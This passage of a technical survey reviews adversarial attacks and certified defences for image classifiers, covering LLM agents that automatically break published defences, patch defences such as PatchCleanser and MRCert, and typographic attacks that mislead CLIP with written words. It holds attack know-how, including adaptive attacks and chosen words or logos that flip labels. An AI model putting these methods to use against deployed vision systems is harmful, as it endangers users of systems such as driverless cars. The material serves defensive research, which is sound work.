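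The conference version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July 2025, has higher scores:

| Model | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so skill on tidy code is a poor predictor of skill on research code. Some of the defences already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training, but this seems to have helped little, since giving the model the earlier attack paper did not improve its results much.

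A break in this benchmark is also not conclusive, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes had to simplify a defence's implementation or guess its settings. Even so, the 2020 statement that adaptive attacks cannot be automated needs qualifying, since by mid-2025 agents could automate them for more than a third of real defences. Those models are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably break more. In the first round, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which is cheap enough for researchers to test their own defence before publishing it.

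## 2018 to 2026: defences against patches, from image clean-up to proofs

A patch attack leaves most of the picture untouched, so if a defender could find and cover the patch, the classifier would only have to recognise a partly hidden scene. The earliest defences searched for regions that looked like a patch, and attackers who knew the search rule got around them. Since 2020 researchers have developed methods that don't need to recognise the patch. These methods assume a maximum patch size and prove, for some images, that no patch up to that size can change the label, whatever its colours or position.

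### Finding and erasing the patch

In 2018 Hayes proposed digital watermarking. This defence measures how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's loss, looks for unusually dense clusters of influential pixels and masks them out. Local gradient smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues published in 2019, examines only the picture. Colours inside a computed patch tend to change sharply from one pixel to the next, so the method measures this sharpness $g(x)$ at every point and suppresses the pixels where it is high:

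$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda\, g(x))$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Both defences did well against attackers who ignored them.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, repeated those tests with adaptive attacks. Against local gradient smoothing, they computed the gradient through the smoothing step. The masking step in digital watermarking has no useful derivative, so they used BPDA, treating the step as if it returned the image unchanged. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image, as the original tests had. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The smallest patch covers about 2% of the image.

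| Patch size | Smoothing, attack ignores it | Smoothing, adaptive attack | Watermarking, attack ignores it | Watermarking, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues had reported that their method withstood BPDA. The new attack didn't need BPDA, because enough of the gradient passed through the smoothing operation.

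Digital watermarking also damages ordinary pictures, because it always removes something, and when there is no patch it removes part of what the classifier needs. On CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues found that the defended networks correctly labelled 45.3% of unaltered images, but 59.3% of images with a simple 5 × 5 patch. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy on the patched images to 15.6%. *Jujutsu* (2021), which proposes a two-stage defence, notes that earlier detectors flag many harmless images because natural features can also exceed their thresholds.

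That later defence is empirical, like the methods its paper criticises, so its results hold only for the attacks it was tested against. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) makes the same point about image clean-up in general and cites the defeat of the two early methods as evidence.

In adversarial training, the network learns from images containing patches computed against it, so the defence doesn't need to locate the patch. Chiang and colleagues left this method out of their comparison. They pointed out that it gives no guarantee, and that under another type of perturbation budget, a stronger attack had found 47% more adversarial examples than gradient attacks did. They also lacked the computing power to train against every possible patch position. Their study therefore doesn't show whether adversarial training would have withstood attacks better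 than the two clean-up methods.

### Certificates from interval bounds

The same paper introduced the first certified defence against patches. Suppose the patch is in a known position. Every colour value under it could be anything from 0 to 1, while every value outside it is fixed. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network. If a layer computes $Wx + b$ and its inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

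$$W\,\frac{u+l}{2} + b \;-\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W\,\frac{u+l}{2} + b \;+\; |W|\,\frac{u-l}{2}$$

For example, a unit might add 0.5 times one pixel and subtract 0.8 times another. If the first pixel is under the patch and the second has the value 0.3, the output lies between −0.24 and 0.26. The next layer starts from this range. At the end, the program certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. It repeats the calculation for every position of the patch, of which there are 784 for a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image.

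The ranges are wider than they need to be, because the calculation lets every unit reach its own extreme at the same time, even if no single patch could cause this. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the ranges narrow, using the bounds in the loss. Doing so for every patch position took 56 hours for one small CIFAR-10 network. They got better results from a larger network trained on a few sampled positions per image:

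| Images and patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 2 | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | 65.8% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 47.8% | 30.3% |

The MNIST row comes from smaller networks trained on every patch position. The guarantee also extended to patch shapes not used in training. For patches of about 25 pixels on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 25.1% for rectangles and 29.0% for straight lines.

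With this defence, the network labelled only 47.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas an ordinary network can label about 95% correctly. Chiang and colleagues thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### Voting over small views

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, obtained a guarantee without following ranges through the network. Their classifier labels the picture using only one narrow column of it at a time. The column moves along by one pixel, wrapping around at the edge, until there is one vote for every starting position, and the class with the most votes becomes the final label.

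A patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $m+s-1$ columns of width $s$. In the worst case, the attacker takes all of these votes from the leading class $c$ and gives them to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by twice that number. The label is safe if

$$n_c > \max_{c' \ne c} n_{c'} + 2(m+s-1)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 columns. If each column is 4 pixels wide and the patch is 5 × 5, the patch touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 columns. Suppose "cat" has 22 votes, "dog" has 5 and other classes share the remaining 5. The lead is 17, just above the required 16. Even if the attacker turns eight cat votes into dog votes, "cat" still wins by 14 to 13. If the count had been 21 to 6, "dog" would have won by 14 to 13 after the same attack, so the image would not have been certified.

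The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker computes the patch. It assumes only that the pixels in columns outside the patch are unchanged.

An earlier method by the same researchers classified images from a few randomly selected pixels, which protects against changes to scattered pixels. On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels kept, there are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ possible selections, so a program can only estimate the vote from a sample. With columns it can count every vote, which is why the newer method is called "derandomised". On CIFAR-10, an exact count certified 57.4% of validation images, compared with 50.4% when the votes came from random columns. Allowing the classifier to abstain or vote for several classes added less than one percentage point there, but helped much more on MNIST.

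On the CIFAR-10 test set, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images against 5 × 5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. The interval method certified far fewer images there, though it remained better on MNIST. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified about 14% of images against 42 × 42 patches, with a clean accuracy of about 44%.

Local gradient smoothing also kept 14% accuracy under adaptive attack, but this was measured against only one attack, with patches in the corners. The certified figure holds for every patch in every position.

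The certificate also does not cover changes outside the patch. When Levine and Feizi attacked their CIFAR-10 model with faint changes to every pixel, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### PatchGuard and vision transformers

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why small patches have such large effects on ordinary convolutional networks. First, a feature near the end of ResNet-50 responds to a region of 483 by 483 pixels, called its receptive field. This is larger than the whole image, so a patch almost anywhere can influence most of the features. Second, the patch produces extremely large values for the attacker's class, and a plain average lets a few such values decide the label. In the paper's ImageNet tests, a patch covering 3% of the picture led to wrong labels 99.9% of the time.

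PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, for example 17 by 17 pixels, so that a patch reaches only a limited block of features. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring fields $s$ pixels apart, the block is at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features wide. With a patch of 32 pixels, fields of 17 pixels and a spacing of 8, this gives 6. For each class, the defence finds the block of this size that contributes most to the class's score and removes it. It then adds up the remaining features and picks the class with the highest total.

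An attacker gains nothing by making the patch's features very large. Let $t$ be the evidence for the attacker's class outside the patch, $e$ the evidence inside it and $e'$ the evidence in the removed block. The defence removes the strongest block, so $e' \ge e$, and the final score is

$$t + e - e' \le t$$

If the removed block overlaps the patch, the program counts the shared part only once and the same limit applies. The attacker can still set the correct class's evidence under the patch to zero, and the defence then removes another block of genuine evidence. An image is certified if the correct class still wins after both losses for every position of the patch.

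On ImageNet, against a patch covering 2% of the image, this defence certified 26.0% of images, nearly twice as many as derandomised smoothing. Clean accuracy was only 54.6%, because features computed from small regions don't capture an object's overall shape.

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) went back to voting over columns but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A vision transformer can leave out every image token that lies entirely outside the column, which saves most of the computation, whereas a convolutional network must also process the blank areas. Attention also connects the remaining tokens from the first layer on.

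An image 224 pixels wide has 224 overlapping columns, each 19 pixels wide, and the classifier's prediction for each column counts as one vote. A 32 × 32 patch can touch 50 columns, and each changed vote can reduce the leading class's margin by two, so that class must lead by more than 100 votes. A ResNet-50 met this condition for 18.3% of ImageNet images. ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, met it for 31.6%, and the larger ViT-B for 38.3%, with a clean accuracy of 69.3%.

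Using only every tenth column made the ViT-B about ten times faster and lowered its certified accuracy by 1.4 points. At that setting, 1,024 images took 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds for an undefended ViT-B and 149.5 seconds for the original column method. Later voting methods have raised certified accuracy to about 41%, with clean accuracy of around 71%.

### PatchCleanser's double masking

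Column voting bases each vote on a very small part of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides only a small part at a time, so it can use any strong image classifier. It starts with a set of overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The standard set has 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid, each 64 pixels wide for a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image.

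Nobody knows which mask has covered the patch, and the attacker may be able to control the labels under all the others. The defence therefore works in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the 36 results.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classify again.
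4. If all 36 of these results have the same label as the first mask gave, return that label.
5. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The procedure is certain to return the correct label $y$ for every patched version of a clean image $x$ if the classifier $f$ labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks:

$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

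The proof is short. Call the mask that covers the patch $m^*$. Once $m^*$ is in place, the patched image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. It therefore receives the label $y$, with or without any second mask. There are only three places where the algorithm could return a wrong label:

- **Step 2.** The result for $m^*$ is $y$, so the masks cannot all agree on a wrong label.
- **Step 4.** Suppose a first mask misses part of the patch and gives a wrong label. One of the second masks is $m^*$, which covers the patch and brings back $y$. The second round therefore cannot agree on the wrong label.
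- **Step 5.** If the majority is wrong, $m^*$ belongs to the minority. All of its second-round results are $y$, so step 4 returns $y$ and the algorithm never reaches step 5.

To certify an image, a program checks the classifier's label for the clean version under every pair of masks. Thirty-six masks give 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks. Pairing each mask with itself, which is the same as using it alone, adds 36 cases, and all 666 labels must be correct. If mistakes were independent, a classifier that was right on 99.9% of masked images would have only about half of its images certified. In practice mistakes cluster on difficult images, so the share is higher.

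Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer to certify 66.4% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 1% of the image, 62.1% at 2% and 59.0% at 3%. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed within one percentage point of the undefended model's 84.8%. The table compares methods on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
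| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Column voting with a vision transformer (ViT-B) | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |

PatchCleanser certified a larger share of images than PatchGuard labelled correctly without an attack. PatchCleanser started with a vision transformer about three points more accurate than the one used for column voting, but this explains only a small part of the 24-point difference between these two defences.

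For about 22% of ImageNet images, PatchCleanser gives the correct label when there is no patch but provides no certificate of robustness. Some of these images may still be safe, since failing the certification check doesn't produce a working attack.

### Assumptions about the patch

All these guarantees depend on an estimate of the patch's size. If the real patch is too large for any mask to cover, the proof no longer applies. Salman and colleagues point out that each version of PatchGuard has a certified accuracy of zero against patches larger than the size it was built for. A voting defence is more flexible, because the same votes can be used to calculate the largest patch the label would withstand.

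A defender can allow for a larger patch, but this lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls from 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels to 20.5% for one of 112 × 112, which covers a quarter of the picture.

A long, thin patch can stick out from under a mask that would cover a square patch of the same area. Xiang and colleagues therefore added masks for six rectangles that together cover every possible rectangle of up to 1% of the image. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch to 49.8% for these rectangles.

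Defending against two separate patches also requires a different set of masks. The defender has to try every pair of masks in the first round, and the certificate has to cover every combination of four, which for a set of 36 masks means 82,251 combinations, including those that repeat a mask. In another test on 500 images, PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against one patch of 2%, so an attacker does better by splitting the same total area into two patches.

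### Raising an alarm or recovering the label

Some certified defences guarantee only that they will detect an attack, which is called certified detection. Minority Reports, an earlier masking method, raises an alarm if the labels under different masks disagree in a way that suggests an attack. PatchCleanser instead offers certified recovery, meaning that it returns the correct label despite the patch.

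Detection is easier to prove. With the same masks and vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues could tune Minority Reports to certify up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, but that setting reduced clean accuracy somewhat. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, both methods certified around 60%.

The main drawback of detection is that an attacker can set off the alarm on purpose. A false alarm would do little harm in an access system, which could call a guard to check. In a driverless car there is no one to check, and an attacker who wants to disrupt the car may only need to stop the classifier from giving an answer.

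### Lower computing costs

For an ordinary picture, PatchCleanser's first round usually ends in agreement, but that round still requires 36 runs of the classifier. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image for their most accurate setting, compared with 44 milliseconds for PatchGuard. Using far fewer masks reduced PatchCleanser's time to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3% because each mask had to be larger and hid more of the object.

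*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches. The early layers of its network have small receptive fields, so a patch can damage only a limited block of the features they produce. The defence then applies double masking to these features instead of the picture, so the early layers run once and only the later layers run again for each mask.

The balance depends on where the engineer splits the network. The masks add very little computation if all the main layers are in the first part, and the method is the same as PatchCleanser if none are. In a vision transformer with ordinary attention, a single damaged token could affect all the others, so Xiang and colleagues restricted attention to small groups of tokens when they used a transformer for the first part.

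Their fastest versions ran at about the speed of an undefended vision transformer and certified over 18 percentage points more of ImageNet than earlier fast defences did. Matching PatchCleanser's accuracy still takes more time, but defenders can now choose settings that balance speed and accuracy.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, November 2025) drops PatchCleanser's second round of masking. It arranges the masks so that exactly $k$ of them completely cover each possible patch. If the labels disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that class. The number of classifications then grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's.

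The arrangement ensures that $k$ masks hide the patch, but this alone doesn't stop an attacker from making a wrong label appear $k$ times under the remaining masks. PatchCleanser uses a second round to catch such labels. The gain therefore depends on a further argument that rules this case out.

### Images that arrive with a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates come from a laboratory check that uses clean images and their correct labels, neither of which a camera supplies in use. Certified accuracy on a test set indicates how often the defence should work, but a user can't tell whether the label for a particular picture is guaranteed.

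PatchCleanser's certification check can be run without the correct label by testing whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this version can't certify the label after a successful attack on an image that PatchCleanser had certified. The unmasked image gets the attacker's label and the mask that covers the patch restores the original one, so the two always disagree. The defence still returns the correct label but can't certify it.

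MRCert uses up to four masks and treats the picture differently depending on what the first checks find:

1. If no pair of masks changes the label of the picture, MRCert returns that label. It adds a certificate if no combination of three masks changes it either.
2. Otherwise, MRCert looks for a single mask after which no two further masks change the label. Such a mask has probably covered a patch. MRCert returns the label under that mask and certifies it if some mask passes the same test with three further masks.
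3. If this fails too, the picture may contain two patches. MRCert looks for a pair of masks that gives a stable label, but issues no certificate.

A certificate means that every picture that differs from the incoming one by a single patch would receive the same label. The unpatched original is one of these pictures, so the attacker has not changed the label. The label can still be wrong, because the classifier may misclassify the clean picture.

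Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with real 16 × 16-pixel patches. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images that the undefended model mislabelled because of the patch. PatchCURE certified none of them, as expected from the proof. With 32 × 32-pixel patches, which fooled the undefended model on every image, MRCert's figure was 24.8%.

The extra masks make it harder to certify clean images. Both methods in the table use the same vision transformer on ImageNet. The last column shows how many clean images are certified and have patched versions that are all guaranteed to receive a certificate too.

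| Patch and defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16, PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 × 16, MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 × 32, PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 × 32, MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert also returned fewer correct labels than PatchCURE under the real attack with 32-pixel patches (49.0% compared with 62.2%). It is therefore a worse choice when only the label matters, but a better one for a system that can act on a certificate, for example by proceeding automatically with one and slowing down without one.

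The certificate assumes that an incoming picture contains at most one patch. If an attacker has used two, the clean original differs from the picture by more than the certificate covers. This restriction is more serious than the computing time, which was 34 hours on one graphics card for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 2.4 seconds each.

### Traffic signs and mask-aware training

Masking works well on photographs of dogs because a dog with a hidden ear or paw is still recognisable, but a traffic sign often depends on one small symbol in the middle. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images from a German benchmark with 43 kinds of sign, using 36 masks and a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

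With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of signs for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50, although both labelled more than 97% of unaltered signs correctly. A certificate requires the correct label under all 666 mask combinations, so errors caused by masks over the centre are enough to prevent it. For the small network, the error rate was about 3% with masks near the border, but 50 to 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs with this network, since 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

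Saxena and colleagues changed the network's training but not the defence. They put two of the defence's own masks on every training image, and half the time they sampled the first from the 16 masks nearest the centre. The network had to learn to recognise each sign from what remained visible. The proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so it still applies.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under a real patch, no defence | Accuracy under a real patch, with the defence |
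|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

PatchCleanser slightly reduced accuracy under attack for normally trained networks, because they mislabelled so many masked signs. After mask-aware training, it improved accuracy by 5 points for the ResNet-50 and about 11 for the small network.

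The certified gain of 55 points for the ResNet-50 probably overstates the benefit over the original PatchCleanser. Its classifiers were fine-tuned with Cutout, a method that hides random squares in training images, but the normally trained networks here were not. Some of the improvement might come from training with hidden regions of any kind, and the test doesn't separate this from the effect of using the defence's own masks.

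The 85.7% accuracy is also less certain than the certified 60.0%, because Saxena and colleagues computed the patches against the undefended network. An adaptive attacker could lower the accuracy further, though not below 60.0%. All the patches were digital, and each image shows a single sign that someone has already located. A car's camera system has to find the sign in the road scene first, and the certificate does not cover that step.

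## 2021 to 2026: written words that change CLIP's label

In March 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a legible word can push CLIP towards the class an attacker has chosen. A computed patch has the same effect on a network, but its colours mean little to a person.

Goh and colleagues had been studying what single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to. In 2005 neuroscientists had described human brain cells that respond to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient sees a photograph of her, a drawing of her or her written name. Goh and colleagues found something similar in CLIP, a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". A person detector in an older ImageNet network responded to photographs of faces, but not much to drawings or text.

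They named these units multimodal neurons. They worked mostly on RN50x4, a mid-sized convolutional version of CLIP. To see which words a neuron responds to, they turned English words into pictures and ran these through the encoder. They sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged that 76% had a clear subject, while another 18% responded to several unrelated things. Alec Radford, who had first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, suggested using text to attack it.

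### The finance neuron

Goh and colleagues approximate the score that CLIP gives a class as

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x^{\top} W t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

where $x$ lists the activations of the neurons near the end of the image encoder, $t$ represents the written class name and $W$ is a matrix that CLIP learned in training. Once the user has chosen a class name, $Wt$ is a list of weights, one for each neuron. Anything that activates a neuron with a large positive weight raises the score of that class.

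One neuron in CLIP responds to piggy banks, to words such as "price" and "cheap", and to a row of dollar signs. Because piggy banks activate it, its activation counts as evidence for the class "piggy bank". But its output is a single number, which doesn't show whether a china pig or printed dollar signs activated it. When OpenAI added dollar signs to a photograph of a dog, CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank.

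A few neurons can determine much of a classifier's decision. Goh and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that used only about three of CLIP's neurons per class. Its accuracy was low by modern standards, but the right class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images.

The formula ignores where things are in the picture, an approximation that Goh and colleagues call somewhat extreme. It also describes a convolutional network. For the vision transformer versions of CLIP, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces the reading of text to particular attention heads.

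### A test on 1,000 photographs

Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on everyday objects and found that this often changed CLIP's classification. To measure how often, they digitally added text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the same eight positions and the same font each time. A linear classifier trained on the output of CLIP's image encoder then labelled the images. Without the added text, it was right on 74.2% of the photographs.

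They found effective text by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular words and by trying short ImageNet class names one after another.

| Added text | Attacker's class | How they found it | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
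| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The text covered a similar area in every case, so the large differences in success come mainly from the choice of word and class. "Meow" and the dollar signs don't name the class, which suggests that an association is enough to change the label. Goh and colleagues had searched for text that worked, so these rates are for well-chosen words, and an average word would succeed less often.

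CLIP gave "Chihuahua" a probability of only 17.5% for one photograph of a Chihuahua, because it divided most of the rest among other breeds of dog. With "pizza" written on the photograph eight times, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. For an image of a meerkat covered with the word "iPod", it gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

Goh and colleagues compare this with the Stroop effect in psychology. People are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. CLIP can't take longer over a difficult picture, and its error rate on such words was very high.

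### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

Lettering can help CLIP match an image with its caption. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat text from the image. They ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion captioned web images that other groups have used to train their own versions of CLIP. The software found text in 54.6% of the images. In 61% of these, the text and the caption shared at least one word. Posters, book covers and advertisements were typical examples.

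They then tested how much OpenAI's CLIP depends on text in images. The average similarity between an image containing text and its caption was 0.336. It fell to 0.297 when they painted over the text, but only to 0.326 when they painted over areas chosen without regard to where the text was. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so the difference of 0.029 between the two results changes the odds between two captions by a factor of about 17.

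Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on selected parts of LAION-2B. Models trained on captions that repeat the text in the image became good at spotting text, but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. This is stronger evidence than the count of repeated words, because it shows such captions are enough to teach a model to read.

The tendency to rely on written words can also spread from one model to another. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select the data for LAION-2B and discarded image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. Similarity rises when a caption repeats text in the image, so the filter is more likely to keep those pairs.

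### Misspellings, related words and logos

In the same month as OpenAI's report, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) tested many variations by hand in *Reading Isn't Believing*. CLIP labelled an apple marked "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It also answered "bee" when the written word was "beetle", which was not on the list of classes. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing the label, but larger text reading "mountain bike" or "oxcart" changed it. Writing "meat loaf" on an empty crossword grid also changed the label, but a grid full of other words required bigger letters.

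Noever and Miller Noever conclude that CLIP tends to "read first, look later". Their examples include exceptions, such as a garden spider that kept its label at 81% confidence despite words written in the picture. They chose the examples by hand, so they can't estimate how often CLIP labels the image correctly despite the words.

Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, searched more systematically for text and logos that mislead CLIP without spelling out the class name. They collected about 87,000 candidates from web images and removed any text that exactly matched a class name. They pasted each candidate at random places on images of other classes, ten per class, and kept those that most often produced the attacker's label. They then searched for the best position, which was usually at the top of the image.

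The search found "senors" for the class "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan". Some logos worked without any lettering, including red and white designs for "Japan". Text was the most effective, with success rates of up to 90%, and some combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%. Qraitem and colleagues counted only images that the model still labelled correctly when a blank mask covered the same area, to rule out cases where the pasted item had simply hidden something important.

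Several of the tasks had only a few classes, such as smiling or not smiling, which makes it easier to get an image misclassified. Even so, the misspellings show that a list of forbidden class names would not catch every attack.

### SCAM: the same photographs with and without the word

Text added digitally to ImageNet photographs may not have the same effect as a real note in a room. The largest earlier collection of photographed attacks, RTA-100, has 1,000 images but only 100 objects and 100 words. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) published a more varied collection in *SCAM*. Nine people with different phones took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase written on it. The photographs show 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, in homes, shops and streets.

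Each photograph comes in three versions. The original shows the handwritten word. In the second, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, and in the third they put the word back digitally in a standard font. The note covers the same part of the scene in all three, so any difference in accuracy comes from the writing, not the note itself.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 models that, like CLIP, compare an image with written names. Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note, for example "clock" and "taxi". On average, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points and the digital one by 36. Among models that did well on the painted-over photographs, the digital word also misled the model in about 95% of the cases where the handwritten one had. Digital text is therefore a reasonable substitute for handwriting in such tests,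 though somewhat harsher.

The average hides large differences:

| Image encoder | Training data | Writing painted over | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L-14-336 | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B-16-SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B-16 | CommonPool, filtered by caption | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |

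The first row shows the model that Goh and colleagues studied. It chose between two names, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Its accuracy of 33.9% means it picked the written word about twice as often as the object.

About a dozen of the 99 models lost almost no accuracy. These had received little training and mislabelled between 9% and 27% of the photographs even with the writing painted over. They probably recognise written words too poorly for a note to affect their labels. Including them makes the average drop smaller than it is for the models people would want to use.

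### Training data, architecture and size

Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of ViT-B-16 trained on ten datasets. The versions' accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. The amount of training probably explains part of this range, because the most robust versions processed about a billion samples during training and the least robust processed 13 billion or more.

Two versions allow a fairer comparison because both saw a billion samples from CommonPool, a large pool of web images for experiments on data selection. The version trained on unfiltered images reached 88.7%, while the one trained only on images whose captions OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches reached 71.2%. The difference is consistent with CLIP filtering favouring captions that repeat the text in the image.

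OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6% on the handwritten notes, and its convolutional networks averaged 35.8%. SigLIP models did better than CLIP models. SigLIP models are trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP models are trained to pick the right text from a whole batch. Qraitem and colleagues also found SigLIP less vulnerable, and they suggest that classifying pairs separately reinforces accidental associations less.

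SigLIP's method explains only part of the gap between 81.4% and 33.9% in the table, because those two models also differ in training data, size and resolution. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared two SigLIP models with two CLIP models trained on the same data, the SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and the CLIP models 69.0%.

Vision transformers that cut the image into smaller squares were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because small squares preserve the shapes of letters better. The clearest comparison is between ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16, which are nearly the same network with squares of 32 and 16 pixels. With OpenAI's training data, accuracy on the handwritten notes was 60.8% for ViT-B-32 and 39.7% for ViT-B-16. The model with smaller squares also did worse with four of the five other training sets that allow this comparison, but it did better with the fifth, a smaller LAION collection.

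Larger notes lowered accuracy more than smaller ones. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable relationship between a model's number of weights and its vulnerability, but Qraitem and colleagues report that larger models are easier to mislead with text, which they attribute to better reading. They compared ViT-B-32, ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14. The image squares these models use also shrink from 32 to 14 pixels across this series, so square size could account for some or all of their result.

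### Longer lists of names and other languages

Offering CLIP models more than two names to choose from did little or nothing to protect them against typographic attacks, though the attacker's word was still among the options. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, gave five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B a longer list of classes. On the RTA-100 photographs, the undefended models named the object in 50 to 61% of cases and the written word in 31 to 46%. Westerhoff and colleagues had found that the same five designs named the object in 50 to 64% of cases on these photographs when given only two names.

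Liu and colleagues also used an image-editing model to add words to ImageNet photographs in a way that suited the scene. The results were similar, with the CLIP models naming the object in 55 to 62% of these images and the added word in 31 to 37%.

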